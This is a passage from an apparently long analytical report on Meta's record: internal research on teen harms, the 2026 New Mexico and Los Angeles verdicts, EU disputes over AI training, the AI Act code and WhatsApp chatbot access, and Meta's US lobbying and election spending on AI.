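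This is the clearest support for the second step, because the documents show a known harm, a specific fix, who made the decision and why. But Zuckerberg had also accepted some drops in use. He said in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. And some fixes didn't reduce use at all. When Facebook stopped counting angry-face reactions in September 2020, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and were just as active.

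### Frances Haugen and the research on teenage girls

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021. The best-known was a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The slide overstated the finding, which came from a survey that put the question only to girls who already said they had body image problems. Of those, 32% said Instagram made the problem worse, 22% said it helped and the rest saw no difference. Meta replied that on 11 of 12 subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, struggling girls were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. It also pointed out that some of the studies involved only about 40 teenagers. These points were fair, though Meta's own researchers had written the slide. A survey of girls'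 opinions about how Instagram affects them also can't establish its actual effect.

The survey did give Meta reason to investigate further. Yet in April 2020, according to a suit by state attorneys general, Zuckerberg rejected a permanent ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, citing demand for them and a lack of data showing harm. That reasoning put the burden of proof on those who wanted to protect users. After the leak, Meta suspended plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

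### Arturo Béjar

Arturo Béjar led the engineers responsible for user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about a large survey of Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Béjar wanted Meta to set goals based on such surveys and give teenagers an easy way to report such advances. He says Zuckerberg never answered.

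Meta preferred to publish the "prevalence" of harmful posts, meaning their share of all views. In late 2021 it put bullying at about 0.05% of views on Instagram. That sounds negligible, but if a teenager sees 500 posts a week and bullying is spread evenly among them, the chance of seeing at least one such post is

$$1 - 0.9995^{500} \approx 22\%.$$

Prevalence also counts only what Meta's rules define as bullying. Meta correctly said that the two methods measure different things, but it chose to publish the one that made the problem look small.

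Meta eventually made teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default in 2024 and limited who could message them. Béjar and academic researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features in 2025 and judged nearly two-thirds of them ineffective or no longer available, which Meta disputed.

### The first Responsible AI team

The ranking software was AI, so Facebook's first Responsible AI team could have studied how it spread falsehoods. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped build the company's machine-learning systems, took charge of the team's work in 2018. In March 2021, Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that the company's leaders had steered the team toward bias, meaning software that treats groups of people unequally, and away from misinformation and polarization. One former researcher told Hao that study after study had found that models maximizing engagement increase polarization.

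Bias is a real problem, but Hao argued that working on it was also convenient for Facebook, because it could help the company head off regulation without reducing engagement. She reported that policy staff had even cited fairness to block a misinformation detector because it would have affected conservative posts more than liberal ones. A detector that worked equally well on everyone would have that effect if conservatives were posting more misinformation.

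Facebook's executives correctly objected that other teams handled misinformation, but those teams were trying to remove bad posts from a system that other engineers were tuning for engagement. The Responsible AI team, which Meta later broke up, was in a position to question the tuning itself.

### The 2026 trials

In 2026, juries heard much of this evidence for the first time. The table lists the three main cases.

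| Case | Claim | Verdict or ruling | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Meta misled the public about dangers to children and created a public nuisance | Jury against Meta, March 24; judge against Meta, August 6 | $375 million in penalties and $567 million for remedies |
| Los Angeles, "Kaley" | Negligent design of Instagram and YouTube harmed a young woman | Jury against Meta and YouTube, March 25 | $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages |
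| New Mexico, privacy | Facebook deceived people about privacy and content moderation | Jury against Meta, September | $25 billion in penalties |

New Mexico's child-safety case produced the most evidence. Judge Bryan Biedscheid set it out in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). By 2018, an internal report had described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". A June 2019 test found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that one feature, People You May Know, accounted for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. In June 2023, according to a research presentation, engagement still had an especially strong influence on what teenagers saw.

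The evidence about encryption was harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that employees had calculated that encrypting Messenger, as Zuckerberg decided to do in 2019, would affect Meta's ability to report about 7.5 million cases of child abuse material. But encryption also protects privacy, and Biedscheid declined to ban it on Facebook or WhatsApp.

The jury found 37,500 violations on each of two counts and imposed the maximum $5,000 for each, according to MLex. Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026) reported that the state had asked for about $2.1 billion. Biedscheid then ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had said that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but not to close, and he applied their comparison by treating harm to children as the emissions. The state's expert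 had proposed a 15-year program, mostly for mental health care. Biedscheid ordered Meta to fund five years and reduced its share because other companies had contributed to the harm.

Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that Biedscheid also limited minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, about three hours a day. Another order, nearly five years after Béjar's email, requires Meta to give teenagers an easy way to report unwanted sexual advances. He did not ban autoplay or endless scrolling, because banning them only at Meta would have helped its competitors. The orders cover only New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal, according to Huamani and Schuettler (2026) in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

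The Los Angeles case could matter more, because thousands of similar suits are waiting. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old the court identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Section 230, a US law, protects companies from liability for what users post, so her lawyers focused on design, as New Mexico's had. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube appealed a week later.

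The $25 billion judgment concerns older conduct, mainly Facebook's statements about Cambridge Analytica, a political firm that used data from about 87 million profiles. It is so large because jurors counted the state's entire population of 2.1 million as deceived by some of the statements (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The resulting 43,899,720 violations would have come to $219 billion at $5,000 each, but the judge reduced the amount (Hendricks, *No corporation is too powerful*, 2026). Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta has a strong case for a further cut (*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, 2026).

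The child-safety judgments are small by comparison. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so $942 million is less than six days' profit. If the $25 billion survived appeal, it would equal five months' profit, enough to change how executives weigh such risks.

### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

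Scientists are much more divided over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health than the verdicts suggest. In New Mexico, the psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression. Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health problem would not have had one without social media.

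Researchers usually calculate such a figure from the share of children exposed, $q$, and how many times likelier exposed children are to have the problem, $r$:

$$\frac{q(r-1)}{1+q(r-1)}$$

If 80% of children are exposed, a risk increase of only a third is enough to give 21%. The formula assumes that exposure causes the whole increase. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the state's 2023 survey, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spent more time on social media.

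Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that studies have not definitively established that social media causes mental health harm. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had reached a similar view in 2023 about effects on adolescents as a whole. Biedscheid considered the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive. A judge in a civil case can rule on the balance of the evidence, which is a lower standard than scientists usually require to call a question settled.

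Experiments give some support to the critics. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found in 2022 that as Facebook spread from one American college to another in the 2000s, students' mental health got worse after it arrived. But those students were older than the teenagers in these cases and used a much simpler product. In 2020 Meta ran its own experiment, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later said the method was flawed. The participants knew they had quit, so they may have reported what they expected to feel, but Meta could have run a better study if it wanted the answer.

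The argument about AI doesn't depend on resolving this dispute. Sexual exploitation through Instagram is harmful whether or not endless scrolling causes depression. If Meta's leaders believed a product might be hurting children and still put growth first, that reveals something about them even if the average harm turns out to be small.

### From social media to AI

The cases broadly support the first two steps, but they are not a representative sample of Meta's decisions. The public learned about them because something went badly wrong or an employee leaked the records, while fixes that Meta quietly adopted get less attention. The cases therefore show that Meta has repeatedly put growth ahead of safety, but not how often it does so.

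The parallel is closest for Meta's chatbots. Zuckerberg measures the assistant's success partly by its number of users, many of them teenagers. When child-safety staff warned about romantic companions, he wanted looser rules than they did, much as he had resisted changes to the feed. Biedscheid wrote that Meta had spent much of the trial arguing that teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" when they misused its chatbots.

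The third step is only partly true. Alexandr Wang and most of the researchers who train Meta's best models had no part in the decisions about Facebook and Instagram. But Zuckerberg made several of those decisions himself, and he still controls most of Meta's shareholder votes. Andrew Bosworth, now chief technology officer, wrote in a 2016 memo that connecting people was good even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools. He later said he had written the memo to provoke debate and did not agree with it.

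Meta's incentives differ more between its social media and AI products. Meta had a reason not to fix Facebook's feed, because the posts that did harm also kept people using the site. Hardly anyone wants help with making a pathogen, so Meta loses almost no users by refusing such requests, and a catastrophe would hurt Meta as well. But Meta could lose customers and researchers if it held back a model for months of extra testing. Safety would then conflict with its business interests as it did with the feed, which makes the feed a relevant precedent.

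Meta also now publishes tests for catastrophic risk, whereas it never published tests of the 2018 ranking change. This is an improvement, but Meta had published its prevalence figures for years, and Biedscheid found that they did not adequately inform the public of the risks to young users. Publication helps only if the tests measure the right thing and outsiders can check them. Haugen's leak may also have made Meta more careful about what it studies. Two former Meta researchers told a Senate panel in 2025 that the company's lawyers had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

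Even when Meta responded to harm, it was slow. Nearly five years passed between Callan's warning about Myanmar and the ban on the army's commander. A similar delay with a dangerous open-weight model would be worse, because Meta could not recall the weights the way it could remove the commander's account.

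## Disputes with European regulators, 2023–2026

European regulators can step in sooner than the American juries, which ruled on harm from years earlier. Since 2024, the regulators have delayed Meta's training of AI on Europeans' posts by almost a year and made WhatsApp readmit rival chatbots. They can also fine Meta under the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that accompanies the Act.

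### Training on Europeans' public posts

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The best known is consent, but Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require anyone's permission. To rely on this ground, a company must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh its own interest. People can object based on their own situation, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

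Meta can use the posts of people who do nothing if its legal ground is legitimate interest, but not if it is consent. Most people never open a settings form, so Meta gets far more data under legitimate interest.

In May 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would start using their public posts and photos for AI on June 26. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven countries. It argued that "artificial intelligence technology" was too vague to count as a purpose, that Meta couldn't reliably separate out sensitive data about health or politics, and that nobody can correct or delete what a model has learned. It also cited a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that legitimate interest didn't justify Meta's personalized advertising without consent. noyb reasoned that if Meta couldn't use the data for its main business on that ground,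 it could hardly use the same data for a new, open-ended purpose.

Meta replied that its models needed training on European posts to handle European languages and references, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin. On June 14 Meta agreed to the commission's request for a pause, but called it "a step backwards for European innovation".

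The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, for an opinion. In December 2024 the board answered that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest if they pass every part of the test. It said regulators should consider, for example, whether people could reasonably have expected the use and whether the developer made objecting easy. It also said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because people may be able to extract the data, and that a regulator can order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model. With an open-weight model, such an order would not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

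That gave Meta a possible way to proceed but did not approve its plan. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on adults' public posts and comments and on their chats with Meta AI, and it sent users a link to a simpler objection form. In May the Irish regulator said that Meta had also given people more notice and added filters at the regulator's request. It asked Meta to report in October on how well the measures worked.

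A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on May 23, and training began four days later. The judges accepted that Meta had no equally effective alternative and that its interest outweighed that of users, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. The association also cited the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set doesn't link any one person's data across the two.

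The court's reasoning is weakest for people who can't use the form effectively, such as someone without an account who appears in a friend's public photo. The court read the ban on using sensitive information narrowly, holding that it applies to such third parties only once they ask for removal, which requires knowing about the post. noyb also made a good argument about necessity. It said that if only 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users consented, their posts would be enough to learn the languages. Meta would lose some variety, but the court had no experiment showing how much worse the model would be.

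The Cologne judges ruled only on an urgent request, so a full trial could still go against Meta. But official opinion has moved toward Meta's position. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed amending the GDPR to say that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest.

### The AI Act and the code Meta didn't sign

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, as Llama 3.1's did.

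| Duty | Most models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | No | No | Yes |
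| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model against attack and theft | No | No | Yes |

These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't specify, for instance, which tests are good enough. Independent experts therefore drafted a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. A developer that signs and follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance.

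Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced eight days later that Meta wouldn't sign the code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and predicted that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies that build on them. He pointed out that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules.

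A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that companies that did not sign the code would have to show compliance by other means and might face closer scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral accepted the code even though it had also signed the businesses' letter asking for a delay.

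Kaplan didn't identify the measures in his announcement, but the code does contain details that the Act lacks. Signatories that develop the riskiest models agree to bring in outside evaluators in many cases. Signatories also agree not to crawl websites that European courts or authorities recognize as persistent, commercial-scale infringers of copyright. That promise would have been awkward for Meta, which authors were suing over pirated books. Another reasonable concern is that developers are expected to keep monitoring a model after release, which is hard when it runs on other people's machines. However, Mistral, which also publishes model weights, signed the code.

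Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict or withdraw them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $6 billion based on Meta's 2025 figures. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company outside the code compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and it warns of more requests for information. Meta can still choose its own methods, but it has to persuade the Commission that each of them works, whereas a signatory can point to a text the Commission has already accepted.

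### Why open weights don't exempt the strongest models

The open-source exemption rests on the idea that publishing a model already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. That reasoning does not apply to danger, because publishing the weights does not establish whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Constantin points out that frontier releases tend not to qualify for the exemption.

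For Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion weights per token, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token puts the threshold at

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 42 \times 10^{9}} \approx 4 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens,}$$

or 40 trillion. Llama 4 Maverick trained on about 22 trillion. Reinforcement learning counts toward the total too, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

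Muse Spark Open probably can't use the exemption in any case. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license isn't open source if it requires larger users to negotiate separate terms, as Meta's does. Muse Glimmer has a better claim because its Apache license qualifies and, with 30 billion weights, the model would need more than 50 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach the threshold. Meta would still have to publish a summary of Glimmer's training data. The exemption doesn't cover the closed Muse models.

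### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Businesses can connect their own software to WhatsApp, for example to answer customers' questions. OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and smaller companies such as Luzia and Poke used this connection to offer their assistants inside the app.

In March 2025, Meta began adding its own AI assistant to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. The Italian competition authority opened a case that July over the prominence Meta gave the assistant. On October 15, Meta changed its terms to exclude companies that offered AI as their "primary functionality". The exclusion applied immediately to new companies, while existing services had until January 15, 2026 to leave, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion*.

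Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, but dominance itself is legal. Even a dominant company can usually refuse to share what it has built unless rivals can't compete without it. In a 2025 case about Google's car software, the EU's highest court relaxed that condition for platforms that the owner had designed for other companies to use. The ruling is relevant to Meta because the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the connection to WhatsApp as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

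Antitrust cases take years, so regulators can impose interim measures if they see an apparent breach and a risk of serious, irreparable harm to competition. The Italian Competition Authority did so on December 24, 2025, when it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy (*A576*, 2025). Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots had strained systems not designed for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025).

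The Commission had opened its own case for the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) earlier that month. After the Commission sent formal objections in February 2026, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reported that Italy already had a fee of €0.0572 per message. Across Europe, the fee ranged from €0.049 to €0.1323, according to El Output's *WhatsApp opens the door to rival AI chatbots in Europe*.

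Those are small sums for a shop that sends a customer two replies. A chatbot that sends one person 20 messages a day would owe, at the Italian rate,

$$20 \times 30 \times €0.0572 \approx €34 \text{ a month,}$$

and most people pay nothing for a chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026) judged in April that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It also extended the case to Italy, whose authority later closed its own, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026).

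Meta stopped charging in the European Economic Area on May 13 (*New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*). On June 9 the Commission ordered it to provide free access until the case is decided, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). This was only the second interim order under the EU's current competition law, after one against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10% of its yearly revenue, about $20 billion, plus daily penalties of up to about $28 million.

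Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" that gave OpenAI and other giants a paid product at the expense of European businesses, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). The complaint was weak in June because Meta wasn't charging other businesses for ordinary replies to customers either. It has been stronger since October 1, when Meta resumed charging them. Poke, one of the chatbots that benefited, was open to "reasonable" charges and preferred to pay per user, according to *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026).

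The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The argument about strain is weakened because Meta was willing to carry the same traffic for a fee. The argument about need is stronger for OpenAI, since ChatGPT already has its own popular app. A small company without one has much more to lose from a ban. Ribera, the EU's competition chief, stressed that the order protects newcomers as well. She also answered the charge of protectionism by noting that half of the complainants are American.

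ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in Europe on July 13, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May, confirms that Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The main investigation has no deadline. Elsewhere, Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it. As of October 2026, the other countries where it allowed them were Brazil, where it charges for access, and Türkiye, where access is free.

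### What came late to Europe

Meta often blames European regulation when Europeans have to wait for its AI. The table shows the main cases.

| Product or model | First release | In the EU | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The pause in training on European posts |
| Questions about what Ray-Ban Meta glasses see | April 2024 | April 2025 | Complex European rules |
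| Llama 3.2 image models | September 2024 | No license for EU developers | Unpredictable regulation |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | No license for EU developers | The same exclusion, carried over |
| Ray-Ban Display glasses | September 2025 | Planned for early 2026, then postponed | American demand and short supply |

Regulation clearly delayed the training, which Meta stopped at a regulator's request and resumed after the regulator's review. Its effect on the assistant's launch is less clear. In June 2024 Meta said it couldn't launch the assistant in Europe because, without European data, it could offer only a "second-rate experience". Nine months later it launched the assistant there, before it had trained on any of the disputed posts. Meta had preferred to wait, although the law had allowed such a launch all along.

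Britain is a useful comparison because its data protection law is still very close to the EU's. Meta also paused training there in June 2024, but it resumed in September after talks with the British regulator and released the assistant there in October. This supports Meta's complaint that the EU's regulators were slow and hard to predict, but not the broader claim that European privacy law and modern AI are incompatible.

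The case is weakest for the image models. Google, Alibaba and Mistral all let Europeans download models that could handle images. Meta had more reason for caution because it trained on its own users' photos, but it kept its European exclusion for Llama 4 after regulators had explained how such training could be lawful. The waits for some products have since become shorter. Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-made videos, reached Europe in November 2025, six weeks after its American launch. Meta released Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its power to fine, under a license with no European exclusion.

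## Lobbying and election spending on AI, 2023–2026

In Europe, Meta has mostly responded to existing laws. The United States had no general AI law when Meta began releasing Llama, so the company could try to influence the rules while politicians were still writing them. It started by defending open models. From 2025, it also put tens of millions of dollars into elections, mostly state elections.

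### Defending open weights in Washington

Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance on December 5, 2023, with more than 50 companies, universities and research organizations, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face and Cornell. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not join. The group develops tools and tests for open models and campaigns on policy, which lets Meta make its case alongside universities that do not share its commercial interest in advertising.

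The federal government was then deciding whether to restrict open weights. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study the question. In February 2024 one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked for comments and received more than 300. Meta urged the agency to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a published model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had argued for the same test.

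The agency reported on July 30, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the models and prepare to act if the danger grew. Meta got the result it wanted, but the agency had not found that open weights were safe, and its conclusion would need revisiting as models improved.

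### SB 1047

California came much closer to a binding rule. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued those that didn't. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 40% as many operations to train, so the bill mattered to Meta because of the models it planned to build next.

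Two of the clauses posed the greatest risk to Meta. One required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Read strictly, the early text would have prevented developers from publishing a covered model's weights, because they can't recall published copies.

The other clause made developers responsible for altered versions. Under the final text, responsibility passed to the person who altered the model only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean further training on

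$$\frac{3 \times 10^{25}}{6 \times 405 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens,}$$

or 12 trillion, about three-quarters of the text Meta used to build the model in the first place. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Meta would therefore have remained responsible for almost every altered copy.

Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president for policy, wrote to Wiener in June 2024 that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe", endanger the open models that small businesses relied on, and depend on standards that didn't exist. The AI Alliance also opposed it.

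Wiener and the bill's sponsors, who included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, amended it substantially that summer. They limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, added the $10 million limit on responsibility for altered versions, and dropped a plan for a new state agency. Wiener replied to critics that under the bill, large developers would only have to do the safety testing they had already promised.

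The amendments resolved the objection about shutdown but not the one about altered versions. No known safeguard reliably survives further training, so a developer whose model could help cause a critical harm might have had to keep the weights private. Critics compared this to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible for every machine someone builds with it. Supporters replied that only the developer can prevent the harm, because the decision to publish can't be reversed. The supporters' argument is stronger if a model really is that dangerous, but a company that can't tell in advance might withhold a harmless one.

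The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His main objection, which differed from Meta's, was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, and so ignored both small models that might be just as dangerous and how people use models.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and federal override

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to be able to shut down their models or make them liable for altered versions. TechCrunch reported that Meta had lobbied against SB 53, but a Meta spokesperson called the finished law a positive step toward balanced regulation.

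The AI Alliance called New York's RAISE Act unworkable and in late 2025 spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against it, The Verge reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to make it less strict and closer to California's law.

Meta also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the ban, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt failed that autumn, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override those laws without action by a court or Congress.

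Meta argues that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules. The company counted 1,100 state technology proposals in 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation*. But most bills never pass, and the two main state laws on frontier models ended up quite similar. Meta's argument would also be stronger if it were proposing a comparably strong federal safety law to replace them.

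### What Meta spends on lobbying

In its required quarterly reports, Meta disclosed spending about $19 million on federal lobbying in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. These totals cover every subject it lobbied on, including privacy and child safety, so they overstate what it spent on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put all AI-related federal lobbying income at almost $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders.

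Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the watchdog group Issue One that Tech Oversight published. Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI spent $6.5 million combined.

Meta also spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying in California in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). It gave another $1.2 million to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Governor Newsom. His spokesperson said such gifts do not influence state decisions, while critics say they buy goodwill.

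### The political committees

Two months after the Senate vote, Meta turned to state elections, using super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money on advertising but may not coordinate with candidates. Direct donations to candidates are far smaller. According to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta's ordinary political committee has given $663,200 to current members of Congress since 2021, split almost evenly between the parties.

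In August 2025 Meta announced a California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and gave it $20 million. A national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, followed in September and received $45 million from Meta. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and a Democratic consulting firm run the national committee. In a statement quoted by Quartz, Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, blamed a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". In February 2026 The New York Times reported two more committees, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. The total for all four committees is $65 million, the same amount Meta gave the first two, so that money probably funded the two newer ones.

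In July and August 2026, Meta took back $22 million from the national committee and $3 million from the California one, according to Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them. It can't have needed the cash, since $65 million is less than three hours of its revenue. The reason may be that AI money had become a liability for some candidates by then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly canceled a $25 million donation to another AI committee.

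Meta's committees supported candidates from both parties, especially in states considering laws on AI or data centers. The California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that another Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data centers.

### Results in November 2026

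Meta's election spending was most successful in California's legislative races. Meta funded its own committee, and it and Google are the main funders of California Leads, which spent $17 million. In *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off*, Wolffe (2026) counted at least nine winning Democrats with business backing. One was Mark Pulido, who ran for an Assembly seat in Orange and Los Angeles counties. Before the June primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million promoting him and attacking a union-backed Democrat, Ada Briceño. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. A Meta-funded committee supported another winner, Fresno city council member Annalisa Perea, according to Wolffe's *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026).

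California Leads also backed Republicans, and at least three of them lost, including the incumbents Tony Strickland and Greg Wallis.

The victories are weak evidence of what voters think of AI. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. California sends the top two primary candidates to the November election, whatever their party, so eliminating a progressive in June can decide who wins such a seat. The advertising often had nothing to do with technology. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines AI-funded advertisements, including one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

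The table compares Meta's committees with the others. The figures for the last two come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| Committees | Main backers | Aim | Money | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's four | Meta | Friendly state lawmakers in both parties | $65 million given, $25 million refunded | Perea won in Fresno |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | Business-friendly lawmakers in California | $17 million spent | Most of its Democrats won; at least three Republicans lost |
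| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | About $100 million at launch, just over $20 million left | Lost its biggest competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina |
| Public First | Anthropic, among others | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on one House primary | Its candidate lost that primary |

Marc Andreessen, who gave Leading the Future $25 million, sits on Meta's board. Leading the Future works mainly on Congress and Meta's committee mainly on the states, so they complement each other even without a joint plan.

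The most expensive fight between the industry and its critics was a House primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most Republicans backed by either side in close races lost, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

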